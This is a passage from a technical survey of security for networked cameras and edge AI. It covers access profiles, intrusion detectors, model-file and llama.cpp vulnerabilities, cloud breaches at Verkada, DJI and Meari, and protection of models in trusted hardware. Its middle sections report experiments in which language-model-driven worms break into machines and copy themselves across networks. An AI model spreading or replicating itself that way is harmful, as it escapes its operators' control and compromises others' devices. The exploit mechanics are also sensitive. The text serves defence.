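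Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) profiles, which list the network access a device needs, work well for a camera with a few fixed tasks and badly for a laptop. The network must also verify that a device is using the right profile. If a device sends its profile's web address in an ordinary request for a network address, a hacked device can name the profile of a product with wider access. The standard also allows the manufacturer to put the web address in the device's certificate, which an attacker cannot alter. Older products have no profile, but Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues (2018) generated profiles for 28 consumer devices from recorded traffic in *Clear as MUD*. A profile made this way may block a necessary action that did not occur during recording, such as an emergency update.

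Traffic profiles limit where a device can send data but not what it sends. A hacked camera can still send false alerts to its gateway. It could also leak pictures through an allowed cloud address if other customers share that address.

### Zero-trust access checks

Traditional company networks trust a machine once it is inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST publication, rejects location as a reason for trust. When the example gateway requests the alert archive, a policy engine decides whether to allow it based on the gateway's identity, its condition and the requested data. A separate enforcement point then opens or refuses that one connection. The policy can also require evidence of what software the gateway is running.

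Each device can use its own key or certificate as its identity. A microcontroller can prove this identity through TLS, but the gateway will usually have to handle more elaborate checks on the microcontroller's behalf.

Zero trust does not stop an intruder from using the gateway's legitimate permissions. If the gateway may upload alerts but not read old ones, the intruder gets only new alerts, but if the operator gave the gateway full access to the archive for convenience, the intruder can pass every access check and copy the whole archive.

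### Where an intrusion detector can run

An intrusion detector looks for traffic that suggests an attack. Detectors that use machine learning usually analyse flows, which are summaries of connections with details such as duration, destination and number of packets.

Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026), in *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection*, propose a way to decide where such models should run. They rate each kind of model from 1 to 5 for computation (C), memory (M) and latency (L), then combine the ratings:

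score = w₁C + w₂M + w₃L

The three weights add up to 1 and differ between devices, gateways and the cloud. Scores up to 2.0 mean high feasibility, and scores from 3.6 mean low feasibility:

| Model | Device | Gateway | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve Bayes, a simple statistical model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random forest, a group of decision trees | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Convolutional neural network | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.25 |

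The study sensibly recommends simple models for devices, groups of models for gateways and deep networks for the cloud, but its scores do not support this advice. A model with three equal ratings gets the same score everywhere, and the neural network has low feasibility even in a data centre. This is because Nawasra and Abualkibash use the same ratings in all three places, although their own formulas divide a model's needs by the platform's capacity. If the neural network's computation and memory needs were rated 1 in the cloud, its score there would fall to 2.5, which means moderate feasibility. The ratings come from typical descriptions in the literature, not from measurements.

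The study's "devices" have 4 to 32 GB of RAM, at least 6,000 times the example camera's 640 KB and a higher range than the 1 to 16 GB listed for gateways. The study therefore gives no guidance for microcontrollers.

A very simple detector would fit on a device such as a camera. A linear model that uses 20 traffic measurements needs 21 numbers, or 84 bytes. Collecting the measurements takes more memory and time than the model does, and an attacker who controls the camera can switch the detector off. The gateway is a better place for the detector because it handles the same traffic and the attacker does not control it at first.

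### Benchmark scores and real networks

Intrusion detectors often score above 99% in published tests. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) tested four kinds of model on four sets of recorded traffic. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the training and test data came from the same set, but mostly no better than chance when they came from different sets. The recordings came from general computer networks, so the size of the drop may differ for IoT traffic.

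Tolay (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation*, lists reasons for such gaps: parts of the same attack may end up in both the training and the test data, artificial traffic may contain patterns that make attacks easy to recognise, and real traffic changes whenever a device gets new firmware. A benchmark can also be so easy that machine learning is unnecessary. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022) showed in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that a simple statistical rule beat a group of neural networks on recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet.

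When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if a detector remains as accurate in deployment as in testing. Suppose a gateway handles 100,000 flows a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It finds about ten attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could misclassify only about one in 10,000 benign flows.

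### Fooling and overloading the detector

An attacker can evade a detector by slowing down. If the detector reacts when a device contacts 100 new destinations in a minute, a hacked camera that tries one address a minute can check all 254 addresses on a typical small network in just over four hours without being detected. If the detector keeps learning from current traffic, the attacker can also increase the activity gradually until the model classifies it as normal.

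An attacker can overload a gateway without knowing anything about its model. A gateway that needs one millisecond per flow can examine 1,000 flows a second. If the attacker creates 5,000 a second, the gateway must skip four in five or delay all traffic. Limiting each device's connection rate before traffic reaches the model prevents one device, such as a camera, from using all the capacity.

An attacker could also exploit automatic blocking by imitating suspicious traffic from the door camera, so that the detector disconnects it just before a burglary. Tolay proposes that the model should supply only a risk estimate, while ordinary software chooses a response according to the device's importance. The software might limit a light bulb's traffic at once but wait for an administrator's approval before blocking a door camera. Every block would be reversible and expire after a set time. The main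 merit of this design is that it limits the harm from a wrong estimate, but Tolay reports no measurements and does not claim that it stops attacks.

### AI-driven worms

A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so installing the right updates stops them. In 2026, two research groups tested whether a language model could choose the attacks instead.

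*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a Toronto-led test of a worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. The University of Toronto says these represented devices such as laptops, printers and cameras. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm took full control of an average of 23.1 machines and placed working copies of itself on an average of 20.4. The paper gives the first result as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% is the share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm had correctly identified a weakness. The Hacker News (2026) more accurately describes it as a share of the machines that the worm actively targeted.

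In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of the AI company Anthropic warned on 12 October that small models "may be months away" from being able to copy themselves across IoT devices. They ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a plan of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes.

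Anthropic tested copying separately, on eight emulated Android devices. The two groups' results have similar limits:

| | Toronto-led test | Anthropic test |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 33 simulated | 8 emulated |
| Result | copies on 20.4 on average | all 8 reached in 4 of 5 trials |
| Where the deciding model ran | shared graphics processors | separate server |
| Main advantage for the worm | a known weakness on every machine, no active defences | an open port without a login |

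GLM-5.2 was the only openly available model to succeed in Anthropic's test, and it is too large to fit on household devices. Smaller models managed individual steps but failed to combine them. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Reaching that level in a simplified test would not prove that a worm could survive on real networks. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Anthropic's caveat, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In Saxton's informal trial, a model with one billion weights on a home computer reported switching on a garage light that did not exist.

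### Doubts about the near-term risk

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that Anthropic's experiment involved no hacking and no self-replication, and that its design guaranteed success. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. Kurtzer is right about self-replication, because the model that directed the copying stayed on its server and no complete system reproduced itself on the emulated devices. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the result an upper bound because of the open port. The objection is weaker against the Toronto-led test, in which the worm had to break into the machines. In a separate trial there, 22 of 32 attempts to copy the language model to machines with graphics processors succeeded.

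Other experts responded to an earlier study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the consultant Jeff Watkins considers ransomware and stolen passwords more urgent, and experts expect the transfer of huge model files to attract attention. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that such results might look "far less scary" in a company with even moderate monitoring. Nobody has tested that for the Toronto worm. Its test network had no monitoring, and the worm did not try to hide. David Lie, a Toronto professor not directly involved in the work, told Scientific American that it is a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures.

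The argument about file size depends on the model. The file in the Palisade study was about 119 GB, which takes 16 minutes to send over a gigabit network. A model with nine billion weights stored in four bits each is 4.5 GB and takes 36 seconds. Under the earlier assumptions about alerts, 20 cameras would take a year and a half to send that much data, so a limit on traffic volume could still reveal the transfer.

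### Networks with spare computing power

The example camera cannot hold such a model, because 4.5 GB is more than 2,000 times its storage. The gateway could, if it is a Raspberry Pi with 8 GB of memory. In the Toronto-led test, machines that could not run the model relied on others that could. Operators therefore have a new reason to isolate machines with graphics processors or plenty of free memory, even if those machines store nothing valuable. Cameras should be able to contact them only through the one service the cameras need.

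Guan and colleagues recommend segmentation and zero-trust checks, but they tested the worm on a flat network, the worst case for both defences, and did not measure how much either would have slowed it. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, which gives an operator more time to respond than a conventional worm would. But it also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training. An operator who installs security updates once a month would leave such flaws open for weeks.

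To stop a worm that carries its own model, the operator has to find and disconnect the machines running it, because the worm doesn't need an account that an AI company could block. A gateway normally has a predictable workload, so hours of unexplained processor use are a useful warning sign. Where possible, the operator should measure this from outside the gateway, for example with a power meter, because an intruder can falsify the gateway's own reports.

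## Model files, servers and fleet management in the data centre

Breaking into devices one at a time is slower than exploiting a fault in the servers that manage them. IntelFusions' *One command exposed a 14,500 camera hijacking operation* (2026) describes a campaign that took over about 14,530 Dahua security cameras, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, largely through automated password guessing. This took 35 days, or about 415 cameras a day. In the same year, a fault in the servers of DJI, a Chinese maker of drones and robots, gave the owner of one robot vacuum access to nearly 7,000 vacuums at once.

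Four systems in the data centre offer this kind of reach:

| System | What an intruder can do with it | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | put a backdoor in the next model | tests, which a backdoor may pass |
| Model store | copy models or withhold updates | signatures, which prevent changes |
| Signing keys | make false firmware or models look genuine | the intruder still has to deliver them |
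| Management console | view data, change settings, send commands | none, if cameras obey every command |

### From a downloaded model to a release

Suppose the example manufacturer downloads a network that already recognises everyday objects and retrains it on pictures of doorways. Each step towards a release needs its own check:

| Step | Main danger | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Download | altered or imitation file | compare its hash with one the publisher has signed |
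| Open and convert | file attacks the software that reads it | use a data-only format and an isolated machine without passwords or keys |
| Retrain | poisoned pictures or altered training code | record hashes of the data and code, and restrict who can change them |
| Quantise | somebody swaps the output | repeat the conversion on a second machine and compare hashes |
| Test | tested file differs from released file | test the exact 8-bit file and record its hash |
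| Sign | intruder submits another file | let a separate signing service check the earlier records |
| Release | bad model reaches every camera | release in stages and keep a way back |

Repeating the conversion is useful because the same tool, settings and sample pictures normally produce exactly the same file. Repeating the training on graphics processors often produces a different file, because the processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The manufacturer therefore has to rely on records for the training step.

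A provenance record is a signed statement of which inputs and software produced a file. For example, the record for quantisation would contain the hashes of the 32-bit model and the 8-bit file made from it. The signing service can follow these hashes back to the original download and refuse a file if a record is missing. A separate service should sign the records, because an intruder who controls the training server could otherwise forge them.

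Cherappa and colleagues recommend provenance checks as a defence against backdoors. If researchers discover a backdoor in a model two years after a manufacturer downloaded it, the manufacturer can search its provenance records for the model's hash and find every release built on it. However, these records cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when it was downloaded.

### Model files that carry code

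Many models made with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, come in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data, and one of those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. A malicious file can therefore run code that steals an engineer's passwords as soon as the engineer opens it. The model inside may still work perfectly, so the engineer may not suspect anything.

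Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only a limited set of operations when it opens model files. Earlier versions offered the same restriction as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code even when the option was on.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. The file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. However, some models also need separate Python files that define unusual layers, and those can still contain malicious code.

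### Loaders that mishandle memory

An attacker can also use a data-only file to take over a computer if the program that loads it doesn't check the sizes in its header. Suppose the header describes a block of 65,536 by 65,537 weights at one byte each. The block needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but a 32-bit number can only hold values up to 4,294,967,295 before wrapping around to zero. A program that stores sizes as 32-bit numbers therefore calculates a size of 65,536 bytes, reserves 64 KB and then copies in the much larger block, overwriting adjacent memory. If the attacker chose those bytes carefully, the program may run them as code or use them as the address of other code to run.

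The loader can prevent this by checking each multiplication for overflow and comparing the header with the file's actual length. Checking a signature before loading also helps, as it does with update manifests.

The GGUF format, used by the language model program llama.cpp, has a history of such flaws. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* relays an early case from 2024, which the developers patched within six days. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists more flaws in reading GGUF files and names Ollama and LM Studio among other programs that use the format. In October 2026, vuln.today listed another flaw that could let a crafted model corrupt memory in llama.cpp builds 5899 to 10260.

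### The ten llama.cpp flaws

Data centres, desktop programs and Android apps all use llama.cpp. The example gateway could too, perhaps to answer residents' questions about recent alerts. A flaw in the program can therefore affect both the server where engineers try out a model and the gateway where they install it.

Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, presented ten flaws at the DEF CON 34 security conference in August. These are six of the flaws they discuss:

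| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Status on 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-43631: server uses a model after unloading it | network access, no login; idle unloading switched on | unpatched |
| CVE-2026-43632: same error through other types of request | the same | unpatched |
| CVE-2026-70640: Android code uses memory after releasing it | influence over an app's inputs, and good timing | partly patched |
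| CVE-2026-43627: size calculation overflows | control over a size that an application passes on | unpatched |
| CVE-2026-43629: restoring saved state overflows memory | a saved state that the attacker wrote | unpatched |
| CVE-2026-43630: program reads past the end of a block | an application that restores saved state | patched |

Both server flaws involve an optional feature that unloads the model after a set idle time. They occur when a request arrives just before that time runs out. One part of the server confirms that the model is loaded and starts reading the request, while another part unloads the model. The first part then looks up words in memory that the server has already released.

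An attacker can fill that memory with chosen data first. The released block was 17,816 bytes long, so Tokarev and Itach sent many messages of about 17,800 bytes until one occupied it. This worked about once in 100 attempts. If the server unloads its model after five idle minutes, 100 attempts take more than eight hours.

The two flaws score 9.2 on version 4.0 of the CVSS severity scale and 8.1 on version 3.1. The attack's difficult timing lowers the version 3.1 score, which would otherwise be 9.8 by the formula given earlier. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* warns that an attacker could run any code on the server, but in their experiment Tokarev and Itach only made the server read from an address they had chosen. They say that running code would also require finding out where the program sits in memory.

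For the Android flaw, which scores 7.3, they also describe a way to run code with the app's own permissions. Such code could read the app's private files but not open a command line. The llama.cpp developers replaced the faulty sample code in December 2025, but dozens of other projects had copied it. Those copies stay vulnerable until each project replaces them.

Tokarev and Itach say the llama.cpp developers closed several of their reports without a fix. Five of the ten flaws were still open on 1 June 2026, and Tokarev and Itach published their own patches for those five. They advise operators to leave idle unloading off if strangers can reach the server, and to put a login check in front of the server.

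Later flaws show why limiting access matters as much as patching. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw with a severity score of 9.3 that requires no login and affects an optional component for spreading a model over several machines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the fix came out on 24 November, two days before the flaw became public. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in the same component, which anyone who could connect to the component could exploit. According to the technical write-up *Root Cause*, the developers document that the component is not secure.

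Between 1 June and 24 November, llama.cpp went from build 9445 to build 12658, about 18 builds a day. An administrator can install a security fix on a server within hours, but a gateway manufacturer has to test it, sign it and release it in stages. Until the fix reaches a gateway, the best protection is to let only programs on that gateway connect to llama.cpp.

### Who can use the signing key

A hardware security module creates signatures without releasing the private key, which prevents an intruder from copying the key. An intruder who controls the build server could still use the module to sign a malicious model, so the people who train models should not be able to approve their own releases.

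The module can require approval from two of three people. Suppose each person's account has an independent 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. If one person alone could approve a release, the attacker would have about a 3% chance of getting a signature. Requiring two reduces that chance to about 0.03%. The benefit largely disappears if all three accounts depend on the same login system, because one break-in there gives the attacker all of them. Approvers also need to see the file's hash on a separate computer, or a hacked build server could show them one file and submit another for signing.

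A manufacturer can limit the damage from a stolen key by using two levels of keys. The cameras permanently store the public half of a root key, whose private half stays offline in a safe. The root key signs a certificate for a release key, which signs everyday updates. If somebody steals the release key, the manufacturer can replace it without replacing the cameras. However, each camera must receive notice that the old key is invalid, and an attacker who controls its network connection can delay that notice.

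Restoring an old backup of the signing module is dangerous with LMS, the post-quantum method discussed earlier, because the module could use the same part of a key twice.

### Verkada, 2021

In March 2021, intruders gained access to live video from about 150,000 cameras made by Verkada, a US company, in places such as hospitals, schools and prisons. They had broken into a server that Verkada's support staff used to maintain many customers' cameras, and there they obtained credentials that worked across customers. They could also run commands on the cameras through a built-in maintenance function, so they did not need to exploit a flaw in the cameras.

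The intruders had access for about two days. Verkada later said they had viewed video or images from fewer than 100 customers, though they could have reached many more. The company disabled its internal administrator accounts after the breach. In a 2024 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required it to set up a comprehensive security programme with outside assessments.

### DJI's robot vacuums, 2026

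Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer a DJI ROMO robot vacuum with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers accepted the same token for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, which gave him access to live cameras and microphones in strangers' homes, as well as the homes' floor plans.

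The vacuums exchanged messages through a broker, a server that sorts messages by topic. A topic might be "vacuum/1234/status", and a wildcard such as "vacuum/#" requests every vacuum's messages. According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's broker checked whether a user had logged in, but not which topics that user was entitled to read.

DJI released fixes on 8 and 10 February, although DroneXL reported a week later that one flaw remained. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company discovered the fault itself in late January, has since fully resolved it and found no evidence of misuse. Owners did not have to do anything because the fault was on the servers. The statement also lists three security certifications for the ROMO. Such certifications mainly assess the device, so a buyer can learn little from them about whether the manufacturer's cloud isolates customers from one another.

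### Meari's cameras, 2026

Azdoufal then found a similar fault at Meari Technology, which makes cameras and baby monitors that other companies sell under their own names. Lutra Security's *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL* (2026) shows that any ordinary account could read messages from other people's devices. The broker did restrict who could send messages, so the fault did not by itself let anyone control the cameras.

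Consumer Reports' *Report Sparks Security Concerns About Meari Technology Baby Monitors* puts the number of vulnerable devices at up to 1.1 million. Azdoufal observed far fewer. Messages from more than 2,000 cameras arrived within minutes on one regional server, according to eSecurity Planet's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors and Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*. Azdoufal also found images that anyone could open, weak encryption and fixed credentials.

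A second fault revealed the internet address of any camera. Beardsley (2026), in *Meari OpenAPI device status IDOR*, explains that Meari's apps signed requests with a key that was the same in every copy, and that the server never checked who owned the camera. Beardsley warns that this could help stalkers. An internet address usually shows only a camera's approximate location, but together with the camera's messages it could help somebody choose a target.

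Meari received Azdoufal's findings on 11 March, and the message fault became public on 11 May. At the start of October, gHale (2026) reported in *No Fix for Meari IoT Cloud Platform OpenAPI Service* that Meari had not fixed further authorisation flaws. These flaws, which another researcher had found, could let attackers change settings and obtain device credentials. Meari's platform serves more than 300 brands in 118 countries. Those brands cannot repair Meari's servers, and a customer may not know that Meari made the camera.

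### Keeping customers apart

A service that handles many customers, or tenants, has to check ownership as well as identity. When an account asks to read a camera's messages, the server should look up the camera's owner and refuse if the account is not the owner's. It needs the same check for each way of getting the data, including wildcards, stored images and status requests. Manufacturers can test this with two accounts and one camera on each. An automatic test that tried to read the second account's camera from the first account, through every interface, would have exposed the faults at DJI and Meari.

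Encryption that the manufacturer cannot undo, as in Apple's HomeKit, protects customers even if such a check fails, because anyone who reads the broker's messages gets only encrypted data.

Customers who share computers also need to be separated from one another. Cherappa and colleagues warn that timing a model's answers can reveal details of its structure, such as its depth. A cloud provider can run sensitive models on separate machines, at a higher price.

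### Short-lived credentials

A password in an old log file may still work years later, but a token that expires after 15 minutes is probably useless by the time somebody finds it. The token should also have a narrow purpose, such as giving a support engineer access to one customer's cameras for an hour, with the customer's consent. If Verkada's maintenance server had been limited to such tokens, the intruders would have reached only the customers whom staff were helping at the time.

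Token expiry would not have helped at DJI, because Azdoufal was a real customer with a valid token and could have requested a new one every 15 minutes.

Cameras need a way to renew their certificates after an outage. If the certificates last a day and the renewal service fails for two days, all 10,000 cameras will be locked out. A separate long-term key in each camera, accepted only for renewal, solves this. Each camera should also wait a random time before trying to renew, because the cameras may overload the service if they all try as soon as it returns.

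### Query limits

Limiting requests makes it slower to copy models and to collect data about devices. Suppose the manufacturer sells its detector as an online service. A customer with 20 cameras that each produce 20 alerts a day needs 400 queries a day, which is well below a daily limit of 1,000 per account. Copying the detector with 50,000 queries, as in the earlier experiment, would take 50 days. An attacker with 50 accounts could do it in one day, so the service should also look for accounts with the same payment details or similar queries.

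An attacker who knew the identifiers of all 1.1 million Meari devices would need about three hours to request every device's internet address at 100 requests a second, or about two years at 60 an hour. But a limit on requests would not stop a wildcard subscription, which obtains messages from every device with a single request. To prevent that, the server would have to limit how many devices one account can receive messages from.

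### Staged commands

Manufacturers often release updates in stages but let the management console send other commands to the whole fleet at once. A command to restart, turn off alerts or point a camera at a wall can do as much harm as bad firmware. A manufacturer could limit routine commands to 1% of its cameras an hour, which is 100 cameras in a fleet of 10,000. An attacker with two days of access, as the intruders at Verkada had, could still reach 4,800 cameras. Requiring a second person's approval after the first 100 would stop the attacker there, unless the attacker controlled both accounts.

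The limit has to be outside the console, or whoever takes over the console can remove it. A separate service could sign each batch of commands, and cameras would ignore commands without its signature. In an emergency, such as a worm spreading through the fleet, two people could approve an immediate command to all cameras.

### When the cloud is down or hostile

Dang and colleagues recommend fallback policies for safety-critical systems. The example camera already detects people without the cloud, but this will not help residents if alerts have to pass through the cloud. The gateway should be able to sound an alarm or notify a phone in the building directly. The camera and gateway therefore need credentials for their local connection that do not depend on the cloud for renewal.

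Storing alerts during an outage takes little space on the gateway. If 20 cameras each send 20 alerts a day, at 20 KB per alert, they add up to 8 MB a day, or 240 MB in a month. A camera that also cannot reach its gateway has less room. The 492 KB left in the smaller board's storage budget would hold 24 alerts, a little over a day's worth.

A hostile cloud is harder to handle than a silent one, because its commands look genuine. The camera can enforce a few rules in its own signed firmware, whatever the cloud requests:

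- It never installs unsigned software or turns off signature checks.
- It turns alerts back on after an hour unless somebody in the building confirms the change.
- It sends live video only to phones that the owner has paired with it locally.

These rules make remote support slower. An owner who is abroad cannot confirm a change, and a customer who loses a paired phone has to visit the building to pair another. Because the gateway works locally, one that has lost contact with the cloud will also keep accepting a phone that the owner has reported stolen until it reconnects. A door lock could limit this risk by accepting phones for only a day while offline, with a physical key as a backup, while a camera can safely keep recording for as long as it has power.

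## Isolating the model and proving what a device runs

A manufacturer loses much of its control over a model once the file reaches a gateway in somebody else's building. As with models in phone apps, an intruder who controls the operating system can copy the decrypted weights from memory. The intruder can also make the gateway send false reports about the software it runs. A trusted execution environment makes copying harder, and remote attestation, which provides signed evidence of the software a device runs, makes false reports easier to detect.

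### Protected areas on small and large chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor and its memory that the hardware closes to the rest of the device's software, including the operating system. Other programs can call a few agreed functions inside it but cannot read its data. The space available depends on the hardware:

| Hardware | Example | What runs inside | Typical space |
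|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Arm TrustZone-M | a few trusted functions | tens of KB of RAM |
| Phone or single-board computer | Arm TrustZone | a small trusted operating system and its programs | about 16 MB |
| Data-centre processor | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | a whole virtual machine | many gigabytes |

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) explains that TrustZone-M divides a microcontroller into a Secure World, for tasks such as secure boot and key storage, and a Normal World for everything else. The example camera lacks this division because its NUCLEO board uses a Cortex-M4 processor, and Arm introduced TrustZone-M with later designs. Sen and Dasgupta say that many microcontroller-class devices lack full support for protected areas.

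In a data centre, the protected area can hold a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that shares a server with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the cloud company's administrators cannot read it through the operating system. A Microsoft Azure service extends this protection from an AMD processor to an attached Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

### Why a whole model may not fit

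On the HiKey 960, a development board with a phone-class processor, trusted programs get 14 MB of memory by default. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *ShadowNet* that AlexNet, an older image classifier, takes 242 MB. Trusted programs on such devices can also be slow, because they usually cannot use the graphics processor. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) cite slowdowns of up to 50 times in *No Privacy Left Outside* for models that run entirely inside a TEE.

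Reserving more memory takes it away from other programs. *FlexServe* (2026) measured this on a board with 16 GB of memory. When the trusted operating system permanently held 8 GB for a language model, a database on the board processed 43% fewer transactions. When the operating system instead released the memory after each answer, the wait for the first word of the next answer increased 2.54-fold.

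Better memory management can speed up smaller models inside TrustZone. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) reports inference 3.13 times faster than without its optimisation. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) can protect a whole virtual machine on a device. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) found a total overhead of only 17% to 22% for inference. However, production chips with CCA were still unavailable in September 2026.

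The reference person detector needs about 82 KB of working memory, and its 325 KB of weights can stay in protected flash. Kiri and colleagues say that even compact models need orders of magnitude more memory than a microcontroller's Secure World has, which is too strong for this detector. A better reason to keep the detector out of the Secure World is that inference software is large and may contain bugs. An attacker who exploited a bug there could also reach the keys and update code.

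### Three ways to divide a model

**Protecting some layers.** In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) put only a model's last layers in the trusted execution environment (TEE). They mainly wanted to stop membership inference, and the last layers reveal the most about which pictures were in the training data. Protecting only the last layer added about 3% to the processor time for inference.

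Filling the secure memory with further layers added 10% to processor time during training, but multiplied it by up to ten for a single inference. Mo and colleagues attribute most of the inference increase to starting the trusted program and reserving its memory. A gateway that keeps the program loaded would do this setup only once.

**Disguising the weights.** ShadowNet lets the graphics processor do the large multiplications with altered weights, and corrects the results inside the TEE. For a single weight w, the calculation is

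disguised weight = λ × w + f

where λ and f are secret random numbers. Suppose w is 3, λ is 2 and f is 5, so the disguised weight is 11. For an input of 4, the graphics processor calculates 4 × 11 = 44 and 4 × 5 = 20. The TEE subtracts 20 from 44 and divides by 2, which gives 12, the same as 4 × 3. The graphics processor has to know f for this, so ShadowNet shuffles the random numbers among the disguised weights to make them hard to tell apart. It also adds random numbers to the inputs of the inner layers.

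Sun and colleagues found that inference took 61% longer for the AlexNet network and 221% longer for ResNet-44. Inference time for a model from the MobileNet family, which includes the example detector, rose from 155 to 439 milliseconds. Loading fresh random numbers for each picture took about 200 of those milliseconds. Using a graphics processor saved only 9% to 13% of the time on three of the disguised models and made the fourth 12% slower, although the design is meant to preserve the processor's benefit.

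**Adding a companion network.** *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) trains two networks together. A large one runs outside the TEE and gives poor answers on its own. A small companion inside the TEE receives some of the large network's intermediate results and corrects the final answer. Data flows only into the TEE until the answer is ready, which saves time and reveals less.

On a Raspberry Pi 3, the companion added less than 1% to the running time of three large image networks but 33% to that of a tiny one. The protection depends on the size of both the companion and the network it protects. With a companion four channels wide, a thief who took only the outer part of a network called VGG-7 got 73.3% accuracy instead of 91.9%. For the larger VGG-16, the thief got 86.1% instead of 94.7%. With a companion one channel wide, the outer part of VGG-7 was only 0.2 percentage points less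 accurate than the complete system, so the companion gave almost no protection.

| | DarkneTZ | ShadowNet | MirrorNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test board | HiKey 960 | HiKey 960 | Raspberry Pi 3 |
| Added time per inference | about 3% with one layer protected | 61% to 221% | 0.5% to 33% |
| Secure memory | 14 MB | 64 MB, raised from 16 MB | at most 16 MB |
| What an intruder can read | all the other layers | disguised weights | a working but weaker model |

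The MirrorNet timings are evidence of its speed but not of its security. The documentation of OP-TEE, the trusted operating system used in all three experiments, warns that the Raspberry Pi 3 lacks the hardware to keep secure memory separate. A manufacturer that wants a TEE in its gateway needs a board with working memory protection.

### Rebuilding a partly protected model

An attacker may not need the hidden part of a model. *MirrorNet* reports a test on a small image network with its last layer removed. A new last layer, trained on 1% of the original data, restored full accuracy within 20 passes through that data, because the exposed layers already held most of what the network had learned.

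Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of dividing a model, including DarkneTZ and ShadowNet, against a better-prepared attacker. This attacker starts from a public network similar to the victim's, inserts all the weights that are readable outside the TEE, and trains the result on the victim's answers to a small number of queries. These are the results for ResNet18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10:

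| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Correct guesses about training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 70.4% |
| DarkneTZ, last layer inside | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| ShadowNet | 91.6% | 69.5% |
| TEESlice | 31.4% | 50.0% |
| Whole model inside | 19.9% | 50.0% |

Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights. Their results also undermine Mo and colleagues' claim in *DarkneTZ* that hiding the last layer reduces the accuracy of membership inference to 50%, the same as guessing. Mo and colleagues had tested an attack that examines the exposed layers directly, whereas Zhang and colleagues built a copy of the model and studied that.

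TEESlice is Zhang and colleagues' own design. Other methods train the whole model on private data and then divide it, so the exposed weights contain private information. TEESlice keeps a public network unchanged outside the TEE and trains only small additional pieces, which stay inside. Zhang and colleagues say this is as secure as protecting the whole model. This is a slight overstatement, because stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies of a fully protected model. Still, the other four designs and ShadowNet's disguise did far worse.

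Newer ways to disguise weights have been broken quickly. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which treats each group of weights as an arrow and turns it by adding a multiple of one secret arrow. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke it by looking for what all the altered arrows had in common (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, 2026). If the secret arrow points straight up, an original arrow of (1, 2, 3) might be doubled and then turned to give (2, 4, 90). An attacker who works out the secret direction can ignore the third number, see that (2, 4) points the same way as (1, 2), and match the arrow to its counterpart in the public network.

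This attack recovered at least 99.92% of the matches without sending the victim any queries. The rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs. Using 512 secret arrows instead of one reduced agreement to 48% on a two-class task, which is no better than guessing, but it also required much more computation in the TEE.

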